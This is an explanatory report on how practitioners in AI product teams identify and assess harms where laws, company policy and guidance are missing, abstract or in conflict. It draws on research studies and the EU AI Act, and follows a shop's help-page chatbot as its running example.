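# Assessing AI harms in product teams when policy and guidance fall short

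## Who assesses harm in a product team, and how we know what they do

Companies that build products with artificial intelligence (AI) have to judge, before releasing each feature, whether it could hurt someone. Work inside organisations to foresee, reduce and answer for the harms of AI systems is usually called responsible AI. Some companies employ specialists for it, but much of it falls to other practitioners, meaning anyone whose job shapes an AI product: engineers, product managers, designers, researchers, writers and policy staff. Laws and company rules settle some of their decisions but leave many others open.

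Suppose an online shop is adding a chatbot to its help page, and the team has to decide whether it should apologise when a customer points out a mistake. Customers expect good manners, but an apology also makes software seem more like a person, and people may then trust its answers more than they should. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) describes focus groups with 30 technology workers in the United States, where both sides of this came up. Participants counted such courtesies among the things that make a chatbot humanlike. A content manager found the software's way of answering intuitive, but added that it made errors harder to detect. Some developers, including Anthropic, had deliberately chosen not to have their chatbots apologise. Díaz and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, the industry had no accepted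 standards for developing humanlike features or for dealing with the hazards they introduce, so the shop's team will have to decide for itself.

| Term | Meaning | In the shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A setback to a person, group or society that an AI product causes or contributes to | A customer believes a wrong answer about refunds and loses money |
| Hazard | A condition or product feature that creates the potential for harm | Polite, fluent wording that makes mistakes harder to notice |
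| Risk | A possible harm considered together with its likelihood and severity | How often customers would act on wrong answers, and how much they would lose |
| Policy | A binding rule, either external (law) or internal (company rule) | A company rule that the bot must identify itself as software |
| Guidance | Non-binding help in applying a policy or making a judgement | A style guide with sample replies |
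| Guidance gap | A decision for which policy and guidance are missing, too abstract, out of date or in conflict | Whether the bot should apologise at all |

Hazard is the term most worth distinguishing from the others. Other researchers have called on developers to minimise anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in things that are not human. Díaz and colleagues prefer to treat it as a hazard, because it can also do good, such as helping people judge how far to trust a system, and because the damage depends on the product and its use. A team can work on a hazard before anybody has been hurt and without first agreeing that the feature is bad. To speak of a risk, the team also needs some idea of how likely and how severe the harm would be, and there is no standard way to find this out for humanlike features.

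Existing guidance can also be useless. A policy analyst in the same focus groups worked on fraud, where the traditional advice to the public was to look for typing errors and slow replies. Scammers who use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) make few typing errors and reply at once, and the analyst was no longer sure there was any traditional advice left to offer. Where guidance fell short like this, participants relied on positional knowledge, which is what a person knows because of their job, experience and place in the organisation. So it matters a good deal which jobs a product team includes and when each person joins.

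### Who does what, and when

The product manager sets the team's priorities, allocates its resources and stays with the product from the first plan to the release. Colleagues tend to see this person as the gatekeeper who decides whether an ethical concern changes anything. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 25 product managers and a survey of 303 people in product jobs. It found that product managers see themselves instead as guardrails, who uphold standards set by senior leaders and do not claim independent ethical authority. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team had already dealt with ethical concerns. One said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this." If engineers wait for the product manager to decide, and the product manager trusts somebody further up, it is quite possible that nobody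 has assessed the product for harm.

Engineers and data scientists do the testing that needs access to the model, such as checking whether it makes more mistakes for one group of people than for another. In older studies, this testing came late, often after an outsider had complained. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of practitioners, reports that some teams have more recently begun to examine training data and possible effects on marginalised groups while they are still deciding what problem the model should solve. Engineers also know at first hand how models fail. In the focus groups on humanlike AI, they were warier of fluent output than the people around them because they had spent time evaluating its errors.

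Designers and user researchers (the "user experience" or UX staff) start work at the idea stage, build prototypes and test them with users. Wang, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Responsible AI*, interviewed 15 of them at one large technology company in the summer of 2022, together with eight colleagues in formal responsible AI posts. Responsible AI had not been part of the designers' training or job descriptions. They read the company's internal frameworks anyway, and a few wrote their own when nothing suited their product. One organiser opened a design sprint (a few days of concentrated group work on a product idea) with a short talk on responsibility, so that people would have it in mind before they began to sketch.

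The responsible AI specialists at the same company ran reviews, office hours, consultations and workshops, and wrote lists of possible harms for other teams to use. One specialist admitted to relying on such a list too, because even someone who does this all the time can forget a possible consequence. Some specialists could block a release, but they mostly worked with teams that had come to them voluntarily, so they presumably saw less of the teams that were less interested in assessing harm. Specialists and designers often belonged to central groups and "dropped in" on projects that had already begun, when early decisions had become hard to reverse.

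The term "specialist" covers several jobs. In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2022) analysed 79 job postings and interviewed 14 people in such jobs, and identified seven occupations: two kinds of researcher (one technical, one concerned with policy, design and society), data scientist, engineer, manager, director and policy analyst. The data scientist tests models against fairness measures, while the manager brings responsible AI practices into product development and must be good at managing stakeholders and priorities. Often only large technology companies can afford to hire any of them, so smaller firms rely on published material or consultants.

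Policy analysts work out what a law or company rule requires and put it into effect. They may also deal with misuse after a product is released. The policy analysts in the focus groups talked mostly about fraud, and one had left a transport start-up because forged identity documents, made with other companies' generative AI, were arriving faster than her employer could handle. Much less is known about lawyers. Deng and colleagues list legal teams, compliance officers and procurement staff among the people who shape AI products but whom researchers have seldom studied, so there is little evidence about what legal review adds to a harm assessment or when it usually happens.

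Someone also has to communicate findings between roles. Engineers often have no training in explaining a fairness test to a designer or business manager, and people from ethics or law struggle to turn principles into instructions engineers can follow. In several studies, UX staff and programme managers took on this work. One of these is *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023), which is based on 17 interviews across 12 organisations and five workshops.

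### From volunteers to job titles

Most of the people researchers studied between about 2019 and 2022 were improvising. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners with responsible AI projects and found them working with little guidance in companies that mostly reacted to outside pressure. The researchers compare them to "tempered radicals", a term from organisational research for employees who change a company through small, persistent steps and rely on their own standing to do it. Other studies from those years describe developers who found bias "by happenstance" or started a fairness check after a chat at the water cooler. Staff in one study had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities", a much narrower task than looking for harm.

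Studies published from 2023 onwards describe more established roles and procedures. Deng and colleagues found dedicated posts for responsible AI engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Some companies had standing procedures for fairness testing, written internal policies and committees to oversee them, and a few counted good documentation towards employees' performance targets. The review calls this professionalisation ongoing and incomplete.

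Some of what looks like a change since 2023 probably happened earlier, at large companies, and took a while to show up in the literature. Rismani and Moon were already collecting advertisements for such jobs in March 2020, and the eight specialists Wang and colleagues met in 2022 had worked in responsible AI for an average of 2.4 years. Publication can be slow. For example, the focus groups on humanlike AI took place in October and November 2023, but the paper is from December 2025. The literature also grew. Of the 161 papers, 54 date from before 2023 and 107 from the two and a half years after, so researchers were looking in more places.

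Going back to the same people is a better test of change. The review cites one study that did this, in which Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue. This is good evidence about attitudes but weaker evidence about what teams do day to day.

The survey by Smith and colleagues gives some idea of how far the new practices have spread beyond specialists. Asked what they had done to use generative AI responsibly, 46.9% of respondents said they had considered and protected data privacy, 25.4% had audited a tool and 14.2% had done adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. About a fifth had done none of the listed things. However, fewer than half of the respondents were product managers, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing. People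 who only used AI tools in their work also qualified, and one would not expect all of them to run adversarial tests. The figures probably understate what teams that build AI products do, but they give no reason to think that testing for harm has become routine in product work generally.

Dedicated teams are not permanent either. In August 2026 OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes, as part of a restructuring (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). The same month, *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) described a plan to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, to its lobbying and public policy department. Some inside the company feared that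 the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. Neither team did quite the same work as a specialist who advises on a shop's chatbot, and the work can continue after a team is disbanded or moved. But the studies that describe professionalisation predate both reorganisations, and someone who had read only those studies would not have expected them.

### How the review of 161 studies was made

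Most general statements about how practitioners assess harm now rely on a review published by Deng and colleagues in August 2026. The nine reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew. They then searched four computer science databases, combining terms such as "fairness", "harm" and "red teaming" with terms for research methods, and checked the first 300 results of each query in broader databases such as Web of Science and PubMed. Finally, they followed citations backwards and forwards from every relevant paper until they found nothing new.

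The review included only peer-reviewed papers that studied people, among them industry practitioners working on AI. It excluded papers that only tested a new tool on data. The search covered 2018 to August 2025, and the earliest papers it found date from 2019. Two of the reviewers annotated the papers and grouped the findings into themes. The other seven tried the themes out on five papers each and debated them. The first two then went through the rest, so the final interpretation of the 161 papers is largely theirs.

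| Method | Papers | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 participants on average |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 respondents on average, with wide variation |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 participants on average |
| Contextual inquiry (watching and questioning people as they work) | 3 | not given |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | not given |

The rows overlap, since 18 of the workshop papers also used interviews. The review reports that the number of interviewees per study ranged from 12 to 55, with a mean of 27 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25.79. With that range and mean, the standard deviation can be at most about 20.5, so either the range or the standard deviation is wrong. Nothing important depends on this error, but it is a reason to check the review's other figures before repeating them.

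### What practitioners' accounts leave out

Interviews record what people say about their work. People forget, tidy up the story and like to appear conscientious, and in a focus group they are also speaking in front of their peers. Only three of the 161 papers are based on contextual inquiry, so there is very little to check these accounts against. The accounts are still good evidence that a practice exists somewhere, and when practitioners in different companies and years independently describe the same obstacle, it is very likely real. They don't show how common it is. For example, more than 120 of the papers mention that companies give responsible AI work low priority, but we can infer little from that count about the proportion of companies that do. It is even harder to tell whether assessing harm leads to fewer people being hurt, because the two controlled experiments provide only limited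 evidence.

Surveys reach more people but have their own problems. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 76.57% of respondents ticked "lack of clarity" about what responsibility looks like as a challenge for them or their team, while 27.39% ticked "none" in the same table. These figures add up to almost 104%, so some respondents must have ticked both, unless one of the figures is an error. The survey still supports the finding that many product people are unsure what responsibility looks like, but its percentages are not reliable to two decimal places.

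People who agree to take part in these studies often already care about the subject. Every interviewee in the 2023 study of cross-functional work had experience of AI fairness. Wang and colleagues found participants through their own contacts at the company where they all worked, and looked specifically for designers with some involvement in responsible AI. Such samples are useful for learning how committed people do the work, but they will tend to make the average product team look more attentive than it is. Díaz and colleagues avoided some of this by recruiting ordinary technology workers through an agency, but these participants were further from the decisions, with only four of the 30 working on training models.

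Confidentiality removes much of the most useful detail. Focus group participants were told not to name products or share anything covered by a non-disclosure agreement, and the paper states that it could not capture individual decisions or their effects on product risk. Researchers inside a company can learn more. Wang and colleagues heard about specific projects because they were fellow employees, and they showed participants their quotations before submitting the paper. However, their study covers only one company's practice, as described by its own employees.

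Most of the evidence also comes from a small part of the world. Only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia. Deng and colleagues give two conflicting figures for the United States. In one place, they report that 130 of the 161 papers, about 80%, include American participants. In another, they report that 38.42% of studies recruited in the United States and 14.21% in the United Kingdom. These two percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of papers out of 161, but they match 73 and 27 out of 190. Since 73 papers had authors based in the United States and about 27 had authors in the United Kingdom, the percentages may well describe where the authors work. Until the reviewers clear this up, it seems safest to say only that American and European practitioners dominate. That limits the conclusions one can draw, because practitioners' awareness of these issues varies with national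 law and working culture.

The reviewers are insiders too. All nine had published studies that met their own criteria, and the review's first author, Wesley Hanwen Deng, was also first author of the cross-functional study. Five list an affiliation with Microsoft Research, part of a company that sells AI products. Knowing a field well helps in finding its papers, but it also means that people who had helped establish the field's main conclusions decided how to sort everyone else's findings into themes. The reviewers have compiled a database of the 161 papers, which should let someone else sort the findings differently.

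Most of the 161 studies deal with predictive systems, such as models that score loan applications, and the reviewers say they do not know how far the findings apply to generative AI or to the companies that develop the most advanced models. Díaz and colleagues and Smith and colleagues both asked about generative AI directly, but neither group observed product teams making decisions.

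## Finding which rules apply and where they stop

Before the shop's team debates whether its chatbot should apologise, it needs to find out whether somebody has already settled the question. It makes sense to search six places in this order: the law, regulators' guidance, voluntary standards, company policy, the team's own guidance and earlier decisions. The law comes first because nothing further down the list can permit what it forbids. A specific question, such as "May the bot apologise when a customer corrects it?", works better than "Are we compliant?", which is too broad to look up.

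### What the law settles

Suppose the shop sells to customers in the European Union, where the main AI law is the AI Act. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes the law's four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation and social scoring. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit, can seriously threaten health, safety or fundamental rights and carry the heaviest duties. Systems at the third level only have to meet transparency rules, and the Act does not regulate those at the fourth, which pose minimal or no risk.

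A help-page chatbot most likely falls under the transparency rules, which require that customers be able to learn they are dealing with AI. Clancy (2026) reported in June, in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, that companies would still have to disclose chatbots to customers from August, even though the EU was postponing its rules for high-risk systems.

The level depends on what a system is for, so it can change after launch. If the shop later lets the same chatbot decide which customers may pay in instalments, that use begins to look like credit scoring, and the team would have to classify the product again.

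An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced the postponement. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates, which match the amended article in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
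| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those on transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; a transparency deadline for some older systems that generate synthetic content |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

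In December 2026, the chatbot rule is in force, while a team building a tool to sort job applications has another year before the high-risk duties apply to it. Summaries of this recent change are not always reliable. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026 as the day Parliament and Council adopted the amendments. But the resolution, the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), dates from 16 June, and EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists 8 July as the date of signature. That error does no harm, but a wrong application date could, which is a good reason to check the consolidated text.

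Data protection, consumer and equality laws can also apply to a chatbot, and a search for laws about AI may miss them. None of these laws seems likely to settle whether the bot should apologise.

### One requirement and the decisions it leaves open

For high-risk systems, the Act prescribes a way of assessing harm. The current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. The provider (broadly, the company that develops the system) must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must keep doing this after release, using data on how the system performs. It must remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and give the companies that use the system information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system before release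 and consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

Some risk will remain after all this. Article 9 requires that this residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". Suppose the shop also builds a tool that sorts job applications. Those five words leave its team with several decisions:

- **Who judges?** The phrase has no subject. It could be an engineer, the product manager or the board.
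- **Acceptable to whom?** The shop saves time with the tool, but the applicants bear the cost of its mistakes.
- **Where is the line?** Providers must test against thresholds they have defined in advance, but they choose the thresholds. A tool that wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants might pass at one company and fail at another.
- **How do separate risks add up?** The team has to judge the risk from each hazard and also the overall risk, with no method for combining, say, a privacy leak with an unfair rejection.
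- **Does cost count?** A fix can be technically feasible and still very expensive.

The legal article *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting such phrases through older principles of risk regulation. One of these is ALARP, under which a company reduces a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". That would help with the question about cost, although someone would still have to decide what is reasonable. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information, so a team may identify a real harm that this duty does not cover.

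### Guidance and standards from outside the company

Regulators' guidance is most useful for borderline questions about whether a rule applies. The Commission has published guidelines, with practical examples, on the prohibited practices and on what counts as an AI system. An ordinary apology from the shop's bot almost certainly doesn't come close to prohibited manipulation, but the shop could use the guidelines to check whether apologising to talk customers out of a refund does.

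Sometimes the guidance needs explaining too. The EU has a code of practice to help providers of general-purpose models comply with the law. These are the large models on which other companies build products such as chatbots. The code requires providers to allocate four responsibilities for managing systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which came out in October, explains how to interpret this requirement. It analyses the requirement's wording and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and adds a detailed checklist.

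Voluntary standards can carry legal weight in one case. A company whose high-risk system conforms to a "harmonised" standard, published in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. According to the European Parliament's note, the Commission requested these standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 there was only one harmonised standard, on quality management. The lack of standards was one reason the high-risk duties were postponed, and it leaves teams that want to prepare early with little official detail to work from.

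The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a broad voluntary guide that organises the work under four functions, which are govern, map, measure and manage. NIST also offers a playbook with more specific suggestions. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners are increasingly building the framework into their companies' processes. It can give the shop an order of work and a shared vocabulary, but it won't determine how many wrong answers about refunds are too many.

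ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which it governs AI. *RAI Guidelines* (Constantinides, Bogucka et al., 2024) summarises the standard as a set of requirements for setting up, running and continuously improving such a system. A company that follows it should have a process for handling the apology question, but the people who run that process still have to answer the question themselves. The standard is behind a paywall, so many members of a product team have probably never read it.

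### Rules and precedents inside the company

Company policy can settle things that no law does, such as who must approve a launch and which tests come first. Internal policies have become more common. In several older studies, practitioners said their company had no coherent policy on responsible AI, or researchers found that the company's principles had little to do with daily technical work. More recent papers in the review by Deng and colleagues describe compulsory checklists, internal audits and risk thresholds that a product must meet before release. The prospect of regulation seems to be one reason for the increase, since companies often write policies and assign staff before a law takes effect.

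However, the policies are not always clear. For *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners, who described their organisations' efforts as fragmented and unevenly applied. Several wanted standardised oversight.

Team guidance is usually more concrete. A style guide might include sample replies for a customer who is angry about a late parcel. Such guidance can also reveal problems. Practitioners in one study said Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, written for designers and product teams, alerted them to risks to customers that they had overlooked. But people write guides with particular products in mind, so a sample reply about parcels may be wrong for a bot that also explains legal rights.

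Earlier decisions come last. If another team at the shop has already decided that its bot should not apologise, following that decision saves time and keeps the company consistent. The team also needs to know the reasons for the decision, because an apology from a bot that recommends shoes carries less risk than one from a bot that answers questions about refunds. Some companies now keep databases of incidents and model failures, which make it easier to compare cases.

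### Telling the gaps apart

When the search produces no clear answer, people tend to say that "there is no guidance". This can mean that guidance is missing, too abstract, out of date or in conflict, or that a good rule exists but the team has not heard of it. Asking the questions in the table in order will usually show which of these is the case. The questions are based on common sense and have not been validated as a method.

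| Case | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown rule | Someone in legal, policy or responsible AI work can point to a current rule that answers the question | Follow it, and find out why it had not reached the team |
| Out of date | The rule has changed since the team's copy, or it relies on a fact that is no longer true | Get the current version; if that is the problem, ask its owner to revise it and assess the new facts in the meantime |
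| Conflicting | Two current rules give different answers | Put law above company policy, and policy above guidance; if the rules have equal standing, escalate to someone with authority over both |
| Too abstract | Two colleagues apply the rule separately to the same facts and reach different answers | Write down an interpretation with a worked example, and ask the rule's owner to confirm it |
| Missing | The search is complete and no rule bears on the question | Assess the possible harm directly and record the decision |

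The unknown rule comes first because, to the team, it looks the same as a missing one. Many practitioners in the United States and the United Kingdom first learned about responsible AI through company policies and public discussion, so they can easily miss a rule that nobody announced. The AI Act's postponement makes this mistake more likely. A product manager who read only that the EU had delayed its AI rules could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the chatbot had no new duties in August 2026. The remedy is to ask someone whose job is to know the rules, because searching harder within the team won't help.

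Rules go out of date when a detail changes or when the method behind them stops working. A compliance calendar that still puts the duties for recruitment tools in August 2026 only needs a corrected date. The old advice to spot fraud by its typing errors can't be fixed by an update, because typing errors are no longer a reliable sign of fraud. Even an outdated company policy stays binding until its owner changes it, so a team that thinks a policy is obsolete should ask for an exception instead of quietly ignoring it.

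Conflicts often come from rules that are each sensible on their own. Practitioners in finance must meet fair-lending requirements, but they also face limits on collecting and using demographic data. They may therefore need to show that a model treats groups equally without knowing which group each applicant belongs to. A product team should not resolve this alone, because either using the data or going without it could break a rule that somebody else is responsible for.

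For the apology question, suppose the shop's lawyer knows of no rule beyond disclosure, and company policy says only that bots must be "helpful and honest". Two designers apply the policy separately. One thinks an apology is honest because the bot did make a mistake, while the other thinks it is dishonest because software can't be sorry. The policy is too abstract, so the shop needs whoever owns the policy to interpret it. If there were no such policy, the guidance would be missing, and the team would have to start from the possible harm to customers.

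A team that mistakes an abstract duty for a missing one may ignore something that binds it. A team can also make the opposite mistake and keep waiting for a rule it believes exists but nobody has written.

### How strong the evidence of abstraction is

The best-documented problem with guidance is that it is too abstract. In more than 100 of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, researchers reported that the available help was too abstract for real design and development work. The count includes software tools as well as policies and guidelines, so the figure for written guidance alone is probably lower. Researchers have reported this problem from the earliest studies through those of 2025, when practitioners still struggled to turn their own companies' policies into steps that fitted their engineering work.

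Much of the existing help also deals with a model's outputs and neglects earlier choices, such as which problem to solve and how to label the data. Practitioners working on chatbots especially struggled to assess inappropriate tone and emotional manipulation with existing toolkits. Whether to apologise is largely a matter of tone, so the shop's team can expect less help than a team testing a loan model.

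Bughin's *Doing versus saying* (2024) reports on a survey of more than 1,000 senior executives at large firms in the United States and Europe. According to Deng and colleagues, the survey found that organisations struggled to apply the guidelines published by major technology companies, largely because these did not correspond to particular stages of development. For example, a guideline to treat users fairly could apply when a team chooses data, tests the model or receives complaints, and each of these may be a different person's job.

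The same survey found broad agreement that companies had responsible AI policies, and Deng and colleagues cite it as evidence of progress. Yet Bughin found that practice was scattered, with only a small minority of firms applying responsible AI practices extensively. A company can adopt a policy and still leave each team to work out what it means for their product. Executives have an incentive to make their companies look good, so their admissions of difficulty are fairly credible and their statements about having policies somewhat less so.

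### Deriving guidelines from regulation

Constantinides and colleagues, who worked at the telecommunications company Nokia and its research arm, tried to close this gap with guidelines that match current regulation and suit different jobs. Their method has four steps:

1. They read 17 well-known papers on responsible AI and noted the practices each one recommended. This was a starting selection, not a systematic search.
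2. They merged duplicates and phrased each practice as an action, which gave them 16. They deliberately described what to do and left out how to do it.
3. They revised the list eleven times, using interviews with AI researchers and developers about their current projects. Experts on standardisation compared it with eight ISO standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, and this added six guidelines, among them ethics committee approval and safe decommissioning. Two of the researchers then matched all 22 guidelines to articles of the AI Act.
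4. They simplified the language, gave each guideline an example and assigned it to phases (development, deployment or use) and roles (designer, engineer or researcher, manager or executive).

For the third step, the paper's introduction mentions ten interviewees and four standardisation experts, but its methods section describes five interviewees and two experts.

To try out the guidelines, the researchers put them on digital cards. For each card, users say whether they have followed the guideline and, if not, whether they should later. The tool sorts the cards into "successfully implemented", "should be considered" and "inapplicable", and produces a report the team can share. In October and November 2022, 14 employees of one large technology company used both this tool and a web page showing Microsoft's fairness checklist, for up to 20 minutes each. On a standard usability questionnaire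 scored out of 100, the guidelines averaged 66 and the checklist 44. Twelve participants found the guidelines valuable for learning about responsible AI, and ten thought they matched current regulation.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the guidelines close the gap. The study compared an interactive tool with a plain web page, so the format may explain some of the 22-point difference. None of the participants was a lawyer, and they judged how well the guidelines matched regulation by reading excerpts and summaries that the researchers showed them. The method is meant to serve non-technical roles too, yet all 14 participants, including the designers and managers, listed technical expertise such as machine learning or computer vision. Constantinides and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether the guidelines are easy to use, not whether they work, which would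 take long-term studies of projects with and without them.

The guidelines are also only slightly tailored to roles. Engineers still have to go through 20 of the 22 during development, and people who saw an early version said the main difficulty was the number of guidelines.

A bigger problem is that the guidelines came from research papers and ISO standards, and the researchers looked for matching articles of the Act afterwards. The matching shows that each guideline has some basis in the law, but not that each legal duty has a guideline. None of the 22 guidelines includes deciding whether the residual risk is acceptable, although the researchers matched five of them to Article 9. None includes informing users that they are dealing with AI, which is the part of the Act that most directly concerns the shop's chatbot.

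The researchers also worked from the 2021 draft of the Act, which had 85 articles. The final version has 113 and adds a chapter on general-purpose models, so the matching would have to be redone. They expected to update the list and designed it so that others could extend it. A company could use the same method for its own rules, preferably starting from the duties and writing at least one task for each, with an example and a named role.

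Even then, some tasks would remain open-ended. Under Guideline 3, teams should identify the potential harms of a system's intended uses. Its example includes privacy violations, discrimination and adversarial attacks, but not customers trusting a polite bot too much, so the shop's team would have to think of that harm themselves.

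## Identifying harms from what people already know

The shop's team has no rule on whether its chatbot may apologise, so team members have to work out for themselves who might get hurt. A checklist or impact assessment would give them some questions to ask. Without one, people rely on what they know from their jobs, their own use of chatbots, past failures, colleagues and the news.

| Source | What it might contribute at the shop | What it tends to leave out |
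|---|---|---|
| Job experience | A support agent knows that customers treat a written answer about refunds as a promise | Harms that other people's jobs deal with |
| Personal use | A designer once believed a chatbot's fluent but wrong answer | Problems that don't show in the output |
| Past failures | An engineer remembers an automatic reply that gave last year's returns policy for a month | Failures that only the new product makes possible |
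| Colleagues | A lawyer mentions three complaints about another team's bot | Whatever everyone at the company takes for granted |
| News | A manager has read about a chatbot that made up a company's policy | Harms too slow or too dull to make the news |

Some of this is tacit knowledge, which people can act on but have not put into words. The support agent may sense after two lines of chat that a customer is about to give up, but be unable to explain how they can tell. Positional knowledge depends on where somebody works. The lawyer knows about the three complaints only because complaints come to her, but she could easily write them down. To get positional knowledge, a team has to ask the right people. To get tacit knowledge, it probably also has to show them something specific, such as a real chat, because "What are the risks?" gives them very little to react to.

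### How far personal use and the news go

Nearly everyone on a product team has used a chatbot, so personal use is the easiest source to draw on, but it mostly reveals failures that users can see. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reports how 960 people in the United States responded to 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot. The scenarios drew on reported incidents and illustrated 12 ways in which generative AI fails. Respondents were widely aware of failures visible in the output, such as hallucinations (false statements that a system presents as fact). They often did not know about failures that begin with developers' earlier choices, such as how they collect data. A product team should do better than these members of the public, but many practitioners never see how a model is trained either, and they won't learn it from using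 a chatbot every day.

A different weakness of the news is that people get used to it. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation in 2023. Its governance team offered templates, training and coaching, yet most data scientists did as little as they could. One said at once, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project." The researchers suspect that news coverage is partly to blame. It presents unfairness mainly as a matter of race and gender, so people whose project involves neither may conclude they have nothing to worry about, and overlook privacy and safety as well. This is a conjecture from one organisation, where the researchers relied on notes because they could not record.

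Other work suggests that people start from different ideas of what counts as harm. *Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velázquez, 2025) argues that practitioners' assumptions come from their personal lives, their organisations and the media, while many tools take a shared understanding for granted. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 researchers at technology companies and found that misconceptions about societal impact affected whether interviewees considered the effects of their work at all.

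Nahar and colleagues then tested whether less familiar stories would work better. They built an AI system that wrote short stories about surprising and severe harms from a practitioner's own product. In one, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until a disabled employee gets trapped. The researchers ran the test with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no particular commitment to responsible AI. Those who read the surprising stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary AI-written stories, and added five times as many new categories of harm. More categories do not necessarily mean more harms that would really happen, and the study could not show whether anybody later changed a product. Still, a team that has run out of ideas could try writing a story about an unlikely victim of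 its own feature.

### What 30 technology workers noticed about humanlike AI

The most detailed evidence on positional knowledge comes from the focus groups on humanlike AI. Díaz and colleagues at Google Research recruited seven product managers, six machine learning engineers, six UX designers or researchers, five technical writers or content strategists, three policy analysts and three communications or public relations managers. Of the 30, eleven worked for companies with at least 5,000 employees, nine worked for companies with fewer than 200, and four were self-employed or contractors.

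The researchers held seven online sessions of about two hours each in October and November 2023. The first group mixed the roles, and each of the other six brought together people who did similar work. To introduce the subject, the researchers showed examples ranging from a pet rock to the voice assistant Siri, but deliberately gave no definition of "humanlike". They then presented six blunt statements, which in paraphrase were:

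1. Generative AI is humanlike in a fundamentally different way from older technology, such as Siri or Clippy (Microsoft's animated paper clip).
2. The spread of humanlike generative AI has made my job easier.
3. It brings new or greater risks to my work than other technologies do.
4. I am confident that I know what to consider when making decisions about it.
5. I have clear guidelines at work for designing, assessing or thinking about humanlike qualities.
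6. It will change my work in the future.

Participants voted agree, disagree, both or neither on each statement, then discussed their reasons. The paper reports the discussions but not the vote counts, so readers cannot tell how many of the 30 participants lacked clear guidelines.

Participants meant at least five things by "humanlike". Some meant that a chatbot adapts its tone and goes back and forth with the user. Others meant being able to ask a question in ordinary language instead of keywords. Some meant output that reads as if a person had written it, including the mistakes. One content manager thought ChatGPT's habitual comma errors made it seem more human, because people make them too. Participants also called a system humanlike for doing something difficult, such as driving a car or being funny. Finally, some described their own habit of treating things as people, for instance by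 giving a project a name to feel closer to it.

These differences matter when a team lists harms. If the shop decides to make its bot "less humanlike", the designer may remove the apology, the engineer may make the wording stiffer, and the product manager may give the bot fewer tasks. Díaz and colleagues recommend naming the specific feature instead, and finding how far to change it so that the hazard falls meaningfully and the product still does its job.

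The researchers grouped participants' concerns into six hazards:

| Hazard | What participants described | Who stressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work | Writing guidelines for a quality that nobody can define; checking output; telling forged documents from real ones | Engineers, policy analysts and communications staff |
| Misplaced trust | Fluent answers that hide errors, with children perhaps especially likely to believe them | Engineers and content writers |
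| Believable fakes | Scams that fool more people and are harder to stop | Policy analysts |
| Worse experiences and relationships | A UX researcher having to convince an interviewee that she was not an AI; companies seeming inauthentic | UX staff and technical writers |
| Unequal knowledge of AI | People overestimating a system or failing to recognise abuse | All roles |
| Replacement of workers | Creative jobs and skills disappearing, and writing becoming more uniform | Communications staff |

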